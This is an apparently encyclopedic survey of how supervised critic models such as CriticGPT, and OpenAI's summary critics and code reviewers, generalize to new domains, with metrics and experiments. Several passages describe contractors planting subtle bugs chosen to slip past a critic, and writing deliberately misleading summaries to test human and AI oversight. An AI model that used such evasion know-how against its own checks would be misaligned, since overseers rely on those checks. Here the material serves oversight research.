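# Out-of-domain generalization of supervised critic models

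## What critic models are and how their transfer is tested

A critic model, or critic, is a language model trained or prompted to describe flaws in an answer. Researchers build critics to help people check work that is slow or hard to check unaided, such as computer code, summaries of long texts and mathematical proofs. A supervised critic learns from critiques that people wrote or from people's ratings of critiques, usually for one kind of work. Out-of-domain generalization, or transfer, is the extent to which the critic's skill carries over to other kinds of work.

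CriticGPT, a critic model that OpenAI built in 2024 from a model of its GPT-4 family, takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, a set of comments attached to quoted lines of the answer. In one example, the question asked for a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's answer used Python's startswith() to check whether the file's absolute path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT called this check insecure, warned that "Users could exploit this with symlinks or by naming directories similarly", and recommended a function that compares whole directory names. The warning is correct. A file in /safedir_old passes the check because its path starts with the same characters, and so does a link inside /safedir that leads somewhere else. The recommended function fixes only the first problem. CriticGPT also objected that the program opened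 files only for reading and that its error messages could leak internal details. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), who print the whole critique in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, concede that it overstates these other issues.

### Learning from critiques and learning from ratings

One way to make a critic is imitation. People read answers and write down what is wrong with them, and supervised fine-tuning continues the training of an existing language model on what they wrote. For a question q, an answer a and a human critique made up of tokens c₁, c₂, … (tokens are the word fragments that a model takes in and puts out), training lowers the loss

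L = −Σₜ log p(cₜ | q, a, c₁ … cₜ₋₁).

This training raises the probability that the model assigns to each next token, or text fragment, of the human's critique. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI's early critics of summaries this way. They counted only the human-written tokens in the loss, so the model learned to produce the critique and not the passage or summary.

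The other way to train a critic is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used for CriticGPT. Here people judge critiques instead of writing them. The model first writes several critiques of the same answer, and people rate them against each other. A reward model then learns to predict those ratings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the critic so that its critiques get higher predicted ratings, so nobody has to look at each new critique at this stage.

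Imitation limits the critic to what its annotators noticed. RLHF can in principle go further, since a person may recognise a flaw when the critic points it out, even if she would never have found it alone. But RLHF also rewards whatever raters like, and McAleese and colleagues warn that style sways ratings and that raters may struggle to verify obscure claims. The two methods also differ in what has to transfer to a new domain. With imitation, only the critic's skill at writing critiques has to transfer. OpenAI kept using CriticGPT's reward model after training to choose among candidate critiques, and in such a system the reward model's ability to judge critiques has to transfer too.

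### Scoring a critique

Recall is the share of real flaws that a critic finds, and precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either is low. If the path check were the only flaw worth reporting in the /safedir program, CriticGPT's three comments would have a recall of 1, a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5.

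AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is used when a critic scores each answer by how likely it is to be flawed. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to the same question and the critic or reward model picks one. The measure is how often the pick is correct.

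Many experiments report only judging accuracy, which is how often a critic correctly says whether an answer is right, regardless of its reasons. In *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of flawed solutions with expert annotations, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) criticize research on AI-assisted oversight for mostly stopping there, without checking whether the judge found the actual error. Judging accuracy can also make a useless critic look better than it is. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,860 steps in solutions that leading models of the time wrote to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The experts marked 58% of the steps as correct, so a critic that approves every step would score 58% without finding any errors. The weaker models in the test did approve nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues therefore score correct and incorrect steps separately,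 then combine the two scores.

Recall and precision are harder to compute for free text, because they require judging whether a comment and a known flaw describe the same problem. In *EnGRICH* (2026), GPT-5.5 turns each piece of human feedback into a short checklist and matches the claims in a critique to it one to one. F1 is 2M/(a + h), where M is the total match, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of checklist items. Precision is the less reliable measure, because a claim that matches nothing on the checklist lowers it even if the claim is true and the human missed it. This will happen most in subjects where the human feedback is thin.

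### Five ways to leave the domain

A test is "out-of-domain" if it differs from the training data, and it can differ in several ways at once. Five of these ways matter for critics.

The most obvious kind of transfer is from one subject to another. Recchia and colleagues treat it as an open question whether step-by-step supervision in mathematics, where errors are relatively unambiguous, will help a model find errors in medicine, law, language or biology.

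A difference in length between training and test texts is easier to overlook. The answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged under 400 tokens, and most of the texts summarized in Saunders and colleagues' work had fewer than 2,048. A research paper can be many times longer, and its flaw may be a conflict between two distant pages. McAleese and colleagues say they did not investigate bugs spread over many lines.

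The origin of the errors also matters. A planted error is inserted on purpose, so its location is known; a natural error is one the author made unintentionally. Planted errors are convenient for training and scoring, but skill at finding them may not extend to natural ones. The clearest demonstration comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They taught small models four-digit multiplication from worked examples, a fifth of which contained inserted false steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the right step. They then gave each model a solution that broke off just after an error. Gemma-3 flagged 83% of planted errors but only 20% of the errors that a sibling model, trained on clean examples, had made by itself. This gap appeared even though the program that generated the planted errors could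 exactly reproduce 99% of a sample of gemma-3's natural errors. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen2.5 fell from 94% on planted errors to 8% on natural ones, but on multiplication it fell only from 100% to 78%. These models had one to one and a half billion parameters and were continuing a calculation, not commenting on someone else's work, so the size of the drop may not carry over to large critics, but the results show that training on realistic planted errors does not guarantee skill at finding natural ones.

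An older result from software is similar but needs more careful interpretation. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, a 2022 paper, reports that detectors with over 90% accuracy on synthetic bugs had a precision below 10% on real code repositories. The paper attributes this gap to the mismatch between synthetic and real bugs, but the rarity of bugs in real code could produce a gap of that size on its own. A detector that correctly classifies 90% of buggy snippets and 90% of sound ones has a precision of about 8% when one snippet in a hundred is buggy.

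The last two respects, the difficulty of the question and the strength of the answer's author, are usually correlated, since people give hard questions to strong models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) separated their effects in *Variation in Verification*. They prompted 15 models to give verdicts on one another's solutions and measured difficulty by how often the models solved a problem. Wrong answers were harder to detect when their author was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models' wrong solutions were consistent and well argued, while weak models contradicted themselves. Difficulty had no consistent effect on the detection of wrong answers, but it made the verifiers reject more right ones, because they tended to compare each answer with their own solution, which was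 more often wrong on hard problems. If the same pattern holds for written critiques, a critic should have lower recall on answers from strong authors and lower precision on hard questions. However, Zhou and colleagues tested verdicts from prompted models, not critiques from trained ones.

When several of these things change together, a drop in score is hard to interpret because any of them could have caused it. Pandit and colleagues report that one trained verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 78.3 at locating the first error on the older benchmark ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Hard2Verify has harder problems and solutions written by stronger models, and 78.5% of its questions are open-ended, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench.

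### The same-base control

A high out-of-domain score does not prove transfer either. Every critic starts as a general language model whose training data already includes code, proofs and medical texts, and that model might have found the same flaws without critique training. A same-base control checks for this by running the same test on the model as it was before critique training and comparing the results.

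*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows why a trained critic should be compared with the untrained model. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models to score answers and explain the scores, using examples written by GPT-5, so theirs is not a supervised critic in the strict sense. On held-out data of the same kind, the correlation between the model's scores and the reference scores rose from 0.6355 before training to 0.9518 after it. On an outside benchmark, the trained model reached 0.7556, compared with 0.7520 for the untrained model. Du and colleagues describe their out-of-domain results as consistent transfer, but for this pair of models, training added very little to the outside score. Some of the in-domain gain may also come from learning GPT-5's marking habits, since GPT-5 supplied the reference scores too.

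The clean measure of transfer sets one gain against the other:

transfer = (critic − base, out of domain) ÷ (critic − base, in domain).

In an invented example, the base model finds 40% of the flaws in Python programs and the critic finds 70%, a gain of 30 points. On medical answers, the base model finds 55% and the critic 61%, a gain of 6 points. Transfer is 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2, so a fifth of the gain from training carried over. Someone without the two base scores would see only that the critic's recall fell from 70% to 61%, and would conclude that most of the skill had transferred. The same calculation gives about 0.01 for the real models of Du and colleagues.

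In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) published a similar ratio, the Transferability Index, for models trained to solve mathematics problems. They express each gain as a percentage of the base score, average the gains over several benchmarks, and divide the average gain outside mathematics by the average gain in mathematics. Their results show that such a ratio can mislead. One model got an index of +741.5 on other reasoning tasks although it had become worse on two of the four benchmarks in that group. The index was high because the model's gain in mathematics, the denominator, was small, and because its score on a third benchmark rose from 10.7 to 69.3, a very large percentage gain. It is safer to measure gains in points and report both gains beside the ratio. Transfer can't be measured if training produced no clear gain in domain.

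The control can be unfair. A base model may fail a test of finding flaws only because its answers don't follow the expected format, and two models may differ in the amount of training they have had as well as the kind. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model during training), but the production version of ChatGPT had since been trained with far more data and computation. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained another ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, for about as long as CriticGPT, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the critique data.

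### The price of an expert critique

Researchers put so much effort into transfer because collecting new critiques in every field takes a lot of human time. OpenAI's contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write one critique of a short program. The clinicians who checked medical answers for Recchia and colleagues reported a median of 29 minutes per question. Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of human labour for 200 solutions, or more than two and a half hours each.

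Paying experts does not always produce a reliable critique either. Neither of the two clinicians reached the official answer on 97 of the 319 medical questions, so Recchia and colleagues flagged those questions as unreliable. Those exam questions at least had an official answer. Novel research here means work whose correctness no reference answer, test suite or earlier result can settle, and few people may be qualified to criticise a given piece of it. A critic for such work will therefore have to learn most of its skills from critiques of other kinds of work.

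## OpenAI's 2022 critics of summaries

Critiques are cheaper to collect when checking the work takes no special expertise. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models on more than 15,000 human critiques of short summaries. The task, topic-based summarization, was to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. One passage was a story about a quiet king that ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

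The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. Labellers, whom OpenAI paid by the hour, wrote up to eight questions about each passage. They usually included one that the passage did not answer, so the correct summary was blank. Each critique had to name a single, specific problem; "This answer could be better" was too vague. Labellers graded each flaw from minor to critical and noted whether it was an omission, an error or poor expression.

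### One model to answer, judge and criticize

Saunders and colleagues collected the data in rounds. They first trained a model to write summaries. Labellers marked which summaries had flaws and wrote critiques describing the flaws, and the next model was trained on both the summaries and the critiques. That model then wrote critiques, and labellers marked which ones were valid and helpful. The final model could write and revise summaries, detect and describe flaws in them, and predict whether a critique was helpful.

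Two of these tasks have a yes-or-no answer, and the model's probabilities for the two words give a score:

score = Pr(Yes) ÷ (Pr(Yes) + Pr(No)).

The critiqueability score estimates whether a summary has a flaw, and the helpfulness score estimates whether a critique is valid and helpful. Training one model on everything gave the critic the same knowledge as the writer of the summaries, so the critic should have been able to recognise any mistake that the writer could.

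### The assistance experiment

To test whether the critiques helped people, Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. The summary came from the model, from a person doing the task honestly, or from the same person trying to mislead with a flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers worked either alone or with help, which made six conditions, and a different labeller took each one. Labellers with help saw eight model critiques, minus any duplicates, ranked by helpfulness score. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it.

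Labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws, and most of the critiques they submitted came from the model. They edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted, so they might have been accepting whatever they saw. The misleading summaries provide a check on this, because the people who wrote them had recorded the planted errors. Labellers found the planted error 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so if the groups are independent, the difference is about two and a half times its standard error. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged 71% of the critiques written with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those written without, while the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help.

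The 45% differs from the critic's recall because a labeller could find the planted error alone or overlook a correct critique on the list. One misleading summary said that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents crimes "by the judges and ministry staff", although the passage gives the ministry no authority over judges. The labeller without help complained only of omissions, while the one with help adopted a model critique of that claim. The critic also caught errors that nobody had planted. One honest summary placed two golf-course workers at "the court", and the labeller without help gave it full marks, but a model critique corrected the location.

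Labellers still rated the model's critiques as helpful substantially less often than human ones. In another trial, labellers chose the better of two answers, and their accuracy was measured against the combined judgment of five people. Human critiques made them significantly more accurate, but the gain from model critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The critic's advantage in the main experiment probably came from the number of critiques it supplied. In an earlier trial, labellers found 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four model critiques and 1.31 with eight, and the eight critiques did not slow them down.

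### From 2,048 tokens to 3,840

The training passages had at most 2,048 tokens, but for the assistance experiment Saunders and colleagues chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens because they expected help to matter more on longer texts. They write that they "noticed no degradation in critique writing ability".

This result shows transfer across only a small shift. The longest test passage was less than twice as long as the longest training passage. The summaries being criticized were still at most a paragraph long, and the kinds of text and the pool of labellers were the same as in training. Saunders and colleagues do not report figures comparing short and long passages, so they could have missed a modest loss in performance on the longer ones.

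The experiment also varied who wrote the summaries, though Saunders and colleagues do not present this as a test of transfer. The critic had learned from critiques of model-written summaries, and it also helped with human-written ones, both honest and misleading. This is some evidence that it could handle planted errors and summaries by other authors. But labellers also wrote critiques of misleading summaries during data collection, and if any of these entered the training set, the test summaries were less different from the training data than they seem.

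Later work found a sharp drop at almost the same length. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on choosing the better of two answers, given a text of varying length. A version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned as a critic was right nearly every time on questions about a single document of under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Two of the four were general models without special training as judges, so critique training can't be the whole cause. The scores may exaggerate the loss of judgment, because the models often ignored the required answer format on long inputs. One model scored 0% on a two-way choice at 128,000 tokens, which suggests unusable replies more than bad choices. Some explanations also contradicted their verdicts.

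Newer judges still lag on long inputs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 decision models, which return probabilities for fixed questions without writing text. On ordinary benchmarks of choosing the best answer, five of them were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning. On long inputs, even the strongest trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points, though part of this may be due to inputs that exceeded a model's length limit, which Subramanian counted as errors. Both later experiments measured verdicts, so they don't show how much the quality of written critiques falls with length. Still, given their results, "no degradation" below 4,000 tokens is a poor guide to performance on much longer inputs.

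### The base model's share of the skill

Saunders and colleagues also tested an InstructGPT model, which OpenAI trains with human feedback to follow instructions. It started from the same pretrained model as the critic but had never trained on their task. They prompted it with an instruction alone or with a few examples. The trained critic gave helpful critiques more often, but they found the InstructGPT critiques "surprisingly helpful".

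Much of the skill therefore came from pretraining and general instruction training. A comparison of model sizes also supports this. Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained models of different strength on the same summary data. The stronger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to criticize than those of weaker models. Stronger models had written more of the summaries in the critique data, which may have favoured them, but Saunders and colleagues think this effect was minimal.

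The InstructGPT comparison is close to a control with the same base model, but InstructGPT had its own training with human feedback, so the two models differ in more than critique training. The scores are also ratings of helpfulness, and two labellers agreed on which of two critiques was better only about 75% of the time. The larger problem for assessing transfer is that the length test had no baseline comparable to InstructGPT.

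### Detecting a flaw without stating it

A model can judge a summary correctly and still fail to say what is wrong with it. To measure this gap, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generation (G, writing answers), discrimination (D, telling good answers from poor ones), and critique (C, stating the flaw). They put all three on one scale by comparing the quality of the answers each one produces.

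For G, the OpenAI researchers take an answer as the model writes it. For D, they use best-of-N selection, keeping the answer with the lowest critiqueability score. For C, the model writes one critique of each of the N answers, and a person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is. The researchers then keep the answer that is best according to those judgments.

One way to score a selection method is to compare the answer it chooses with one drawn at random from the same N answers. When N = 2, these are the same answer half the time, which counts as half a win. A perfect selector wins the rest of the time, so it scores ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75. For any N, its score is 1 − 1/(2N). G scores 0.5 by definition. The discriminator-critique gap is D minus C. In an invented example, selection by critiqueability score (D) wins 65% of the time and selection by critique (C) wins 58%,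 so the gap is 7 points.

On summaries, models were better at discrimination (D), or judging whether a summary had flaws, than at critique (C), or describing those flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap was about the same at every model size. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) took this as a sign that models "know about" problems that they "can't or don't articulate". The gap appeared even though the measurement favours critique, because a person discards invalid critiques before selection but does not filter the critiqueability scores.

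The gap could have several causes. A verdict can rest on many weak cues that are hard to put into words, much as a person can tell a cat from a dog without being able to explain how. Some cues may be unrelated to the flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise the writing style of a labeller whose answers tend to be poor. Its verdict would then be right even though it had not detected the flaw. The model may also have missed the right flaw in its one attempt at a critique. When people saw eight critiques of each answer, C improved but still seemed to fall short of D.

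The gap between judging an answer and critiquing it matters for transfer because a model could judge answers just as accurately in a new subject but lose the ability to name the error. Critics can also find errors that a discriminator misses. On code, McAleese and colleagues found that critics caught about 54% of planted bugs in the 10% of cases where their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong.

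### Tests on other tasks

Saunders and colleagues also report results on four synthetic tasks: adding six-digit numbers, satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT), putting words in alphabetical order, and answering exam questions about a passage (RACE). Models separate from the critics of summaries learned these tasks from answers and critiques supplied by hand-written programs. They trained on 50,000 critiques of the same kind of work they were tested on, so the results do not measure transfer.

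The synthetic results show that the discriminator-critique gap depends on the task, so a gap measured on one task is weak evidence about the gap on another. Discrimination (D) outperformed critique (C) on 3-SAT, as it had on summaries, but critique did better on addition and the exam questions. Saunders and colleagues suspect that critique benefited there because a program checked each critique against the truth.

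Saunders and colleagues had the data to test whether their critics generalize across tasks. The critics also trained on 19,194 critiques from an earlier mix of question-answering and general summarization. The researchers could have left one type of task out of training and tested the critic on it, but they kept the older data in training and reported results only for topic-based summaries.

The nearest thing to a further generalization test is in an appendix on debate. The model had to pick the honest summary from a pair written by people, in which the other was deliberately misleading. One method compared the summaries' critiqueability scores. The other generated several critiques of each summary and compared the highest helpfulness scores. The second method improved with more critiques but seemed to level off below the first. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness score favoured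 nitpicks over severe flaws, since it measured whether a critique was valid and helpful, not how severe the flaw was. Critiqueability scores had also worked better than critiques on the model's own summaries, so the change to human-written summaries may not have affected the result.

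## CriticGPT on code: planted bugs, natural bugs and competition problems

Two years after training models to critique summaries, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to critique code. The questions and answers came from the data that OpenAI was collecting to train ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues kept responses in which at least half the lines were Python and used only the largest block of code as the answer. For most of the training examples, a contractor then planted a bug in the code. The researchers tested CriticGPT on more planted bugs, on bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself, and on solutions to programming-contest problems.

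### Planting the bugs

The contractors edited ChatGPT's code to introduce subtle bugs, a step that McAleese and colleagues call tampering. After each edit, the contractor described the bug as if they had just found it in a code review. McAleese and colleagues also gave the contractors access to a critic model and asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This rule was not strictly enforced, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The critic was updated twice during the months of data collection, so ChatGPT had missed many of the bugs and an early CriticGPT had missed many others.

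The contractor who had planted a bug then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was compared with the other three. Contractors tended to overrate their own critiques, but they occasionally rated a model's critique as more helpful.

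The programs were short. McAleese and colleagues list two groups of training data, with answers averaging 313 and 396 tokens and 95th percentiles of 547 and 660. The reported totals imply about 13,000 answers across both groups.

### Training and search

McAleese and colleagues trained the reward model on the contractors' overall ratings of the critiques, plus as many ratings of ordinary ChatGPT answers as their compute allowed. They then trained the critic against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more probable while keeping each update small. They call the resulting critic "RL only". The full CriticGPT adds Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), a search that runs when the critic is used and also relies on the reward model.

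FSBS makes the critic keep looking for problems after it would otherwise have stopped. The program appends the mark that opens a quotation from the answer, so the critic has to pick a passage and comment on it. It samples four continuations this way, and the reward model picks the best two. The program removes the end marker from each, opens another quotation, and samples four continuations of each, which gives eight new critiques. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques, or in the general form that McAleese and colleagues give, n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] with n = 4 samples, k = 2 survivors and d = 4 rounds. The program returns the one with the highest value of

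rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights,

where rm_score is the reward model's score and num_highlights is the number of quoted passages.

The length modifier sets the balance between recall and precision. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. The short critique ranks higher with a modifier of 0.1, by 1.2 to 0.9, but the long one ranks higher with a modifier of 0.3, by 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which produced averages of two to five comments, and used the one that averaged four comments for most of their results. They did not know which balance would be best for collecting training data, because finding out would have required a separate collection for every setting.

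### Why plant bugs at all

Many ordinary ChatGPT answers contain no severe bug, so a critic learns little from critiques of them. When an answer does have one, the rater may not know about it, and then can't mark down a critique for missing it. A contractor who planted a bug knows what a good critique has to mention. McAleese and colleagues found that two raters agreed more often on whether a critique included a known bug than on any other question. Raters also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a planted bug for reference.

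McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on ratings of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on planted bugs, unsurprisingly, but also on natural bugs, the only kind that unmodified code contains. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among the raters produced a worse reward model. If so, the critic learned more about natural errors from accurate ratings on artificial errors than from noisy ratings on natural errors. This would be a strong argument for planting errors in other fields too, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4 did the grading instead of people, and McAleese and colleagues give no figures, saying only that the critics "severely under-performed".

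The result also seems to conflict with the experiments of Wu and colleagues, whose small models flagged planted errors more reliably than natural ones. But the training differed a great deal. Wu and colleagues used a program to create errors and trained their models to imitate the corrections. For CriticGPT, people wrote bugs intended to get past a critic and then rated whole critiques.

### Planted bugs and paid reviewers

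CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs held out from training than the contractors did, and so did ChatGPT when prompted to act as a critic. Raters, who did not know who had written each critique and never rated their own, preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and look things up. McAleese and colleagues read the reviewers' critiques and attribute most of the shortfall to three causes, in descending order of importance: the reviewers made fewer comments, they sometimes did not know the library the code used, and some of the bugs were hard. They think other people could surely beat the models. The choice of bugs did not favour the models either, since contractors had picked bugs that a critic model sometimes missed.

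That selection complicates the comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT. Contractors chose many of the bugs because ChatGPT had missed them, which lowers ChatGPT's score and exaggerates the benefit of critique training. The bugs aimed at an early CriticGPT have the opposite effect, and McAleese and colleagues do not say how many of each kind were in the test. Using a naive extrapolation from smaller models, they estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining computation to catch as many planted bugs as the RL-only critic.

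A critic might also do well on planted bugs by noticing traces of editing. To check this, McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators, models that predict whether someone has tampered with code. They added good and bad code from many other sources to make the discriminators as accurate as possible. Small discriminators struggled and larger ones improved smoothly, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace.

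The discriminators were also meant to measure the discriminator-critique gap on code, but their scores predicted little about how well a critic would do. If a critic could only describe the bugs a discriminator detects, it should have caught very few of those on which the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, rather than the 54% mentioned earlier. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to bring out what a model knows. A test of verdicts in a new domain could therefore underestimate a critic as easily as overestimate it.

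### Natural bugs

For natural bugs, McAleese and colleagues used programming tasks on which a contractor had previously given ChatGPT's answer a low score and described a clear problem. These bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to catch. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, with a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1%. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

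The fall from over 80% on planted bugs to 63% on natural ones is a poor measure of lost skill. A person had already noticed every natural bug in the test, so the human critiques were harder to beat. The comparison with ChatGPT is a better measure of transfer, because both models face the same bugs. Raters preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT 62.7% of the time on natural bugs. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), rounds this to 63% and attributes the preference partly to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.

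CriticGPT's recall transferred less well. Without the search, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs, meaning that it more often missed a clear and severe problem. McAleese and colleagues attribute this to training that had made the critic more cautious and to the production version of ChatGPT having received more training overall. In an appendix, they add that the RL-only critic "learns to omit many types of error that were rarer" among the planted bugs. Their reward scheme could easily have this effect. Contractors rated critiques mainly on code with a planted bug, so a comment about another kind of error was less likely to earn a high rating and might count as a nitpick.

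FSBS recovered some of the lost recall, making critiques more comprehensive on both natural and planted bugs without changing the critic. This suggests that RL had trained the critic to omit some errors it could still find when forced to comment further. It also means that the reward model generalized well enough to pick out useful comments on natural bugs. The reward model helped ChatGPT less. FSBS made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never reached high precision.

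The fairest control is the version of ChatGPT that had trained for about as long as CriticGPT. On natural bugs, the RL-only critic beat it in both precision and recall. Critique training on mostly planted bugs therefore helped with natural ones, even if it also narrowed the range of errors the critic reported. The size of the transfer is harder to state because, when McAleese and colleagues plot results on the two sets against each other, they score critiques of planted bugs on whether they mention the known bug and critiques of natural bugs on whether they are comprehensive. The ratio of the two gains is therefore not meaningful.

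CriticGPT produced fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than ChatGPT but many more than people did, and McAleese and colleagues call the absolute rate "still quite high". In one of their examples, a person had written functions to encrypt and decrypt a message. CriticGPT flagged the code for ignoring the authentication tag, which the recipient uses to check that nobody has altered the message. This flaw is real, since the code discards the tag. CriticGPT also flagged the code for importing its encryption library under the wrong name. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug but do not say which. The comment about the name is more likely to be the hallucinated one.

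People could filter out some of these comments. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques often deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques contained fewer spurious findings than CriticGPT's and were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. At a given level of comprehensiveness, teams of contractors and CriticGPT made fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of the search. OpenAI also reported in its announcement that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug.

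People had noticed all of these natural bugs, but a critic is most valuable for errors that people overlook. The closest test of that is CriticGPT's review of ChatGPT answers that raters had marked as flawless, though most of those answers were not code.

### Competition problems

In the hardest test, McAleese and colleagues measured whether critiques led people to the right answer. They took problems from a collection similar to DeepMind's Code Contests, which uses a suite of tests to determine whether a program is correct. ChatGPT rarely solved the hard problems, so the researchers sampled many attempts at each one until they had one that passed and one that failed. Contractors from the usual pool saw both programs with a critique of each, and had to say which one passed. They had 20 minutes and could not run the code.

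The plotted results show a small improvement with the critiques, but it is not statistically significant. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as problems got harder, so there was plenty of room for a critic to help.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the failure to unequal computation. They sampled many solutions to each hard problem to find one that passed, but sampled only one critique of each program, and the critic could not spot the bugs. This explanation is plausible, but they did not study in depth what happens when the critic also gets more computation. The critic was also an early model of GPT-4's size, without FSBS, so the finished CriticGPT might have done better.

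The format of the test is another possible cause. When almost every answer contains a bug, as in CriticGPT's training data, a critic can do well by always finding something wrong. In a pair with one correct program, a false alarm about that program can cancel out a correct finding about the other. Suppose a critic reports a serious bug in a fraction r of the failing programs and a fraction s of the passing ones, and the contractor trusts it completely, guessing when it flags both programs or neither. The contractor will then be right with probability

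½ + (r − s)/2.

A critic that flags half of the failing programs and 40% of the passing ones would bring this contractor to only 55%. McAleese and colleagues emphasize missed bugs, which mean a low r, but a high s would be just as harmful.

This result is weak evidence about transfer from everyday programs to contest problems, because the problems were harder, the bugs were natural, the critic was an earlier version, and the score depended on a human decision rather than the content of the critique. The experiment also had no control with the same base model. It does show that a critic can beat paid reviewers at finding planted bugs in short everyday programs and still give no measurable help on hard problems.

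### OpenAI's later code reviewers

CriticGPT saw one short program at a time. It could not open a second file or run anything, and it criticized each answer in a single step. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that it "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT. The paper describes CriticGPT's successor, a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The new reviewer examines pull requests, which are changes that a programmer proposes to shared code and that colleagues check before accepting.

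One major change was access to the whole repository, meaning all of a project's files. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the reviewer reads related files, follows the dependencies between them, and runs the code and its tests. Most earlier attempts at automated review gave the model only the changed lines, perhaps with a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had the repository and could run code. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes an example from GitHub's review tool that shows why this access helps. One AI reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing, but a second had grounds to drop the warning because it could read another file that already handled missing products.

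OpenAI also trained GPT-5-Codex specifically to review code, and Trębacz and colleagues report a further improvement over GPT-5 with the same kind of access. Experienced engineers judged both models' comments on recent changes to open-source projects and found GPT-5-Codex's less likely to be wrong or unimportant. Neither account describes the training examples, so it is unclear whether they included planted bugs. The improvement therefore shows that dedicated training can still help a much stronger base model, but it doesn't show that CriticGPT's training method would.

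The balance of precision and recall changed too. CriticGPT's designers had left the setting open, but Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want comments that maximize

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where each C is a cost. Writing S for the cost saved, V for the cost of checking and F for the cost of a false alarm, a comment is worth making only if its probability of being correct exceeds (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm costs another 5. A comment on a bug that would cost an hour is worth making if it is at least 23% likely to be right. A comment on a flaw that would cost 15 minutes has to be 75% likely. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes a default that fits this reasoning: the reviewer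 posts only issues of the two highest priority levels.

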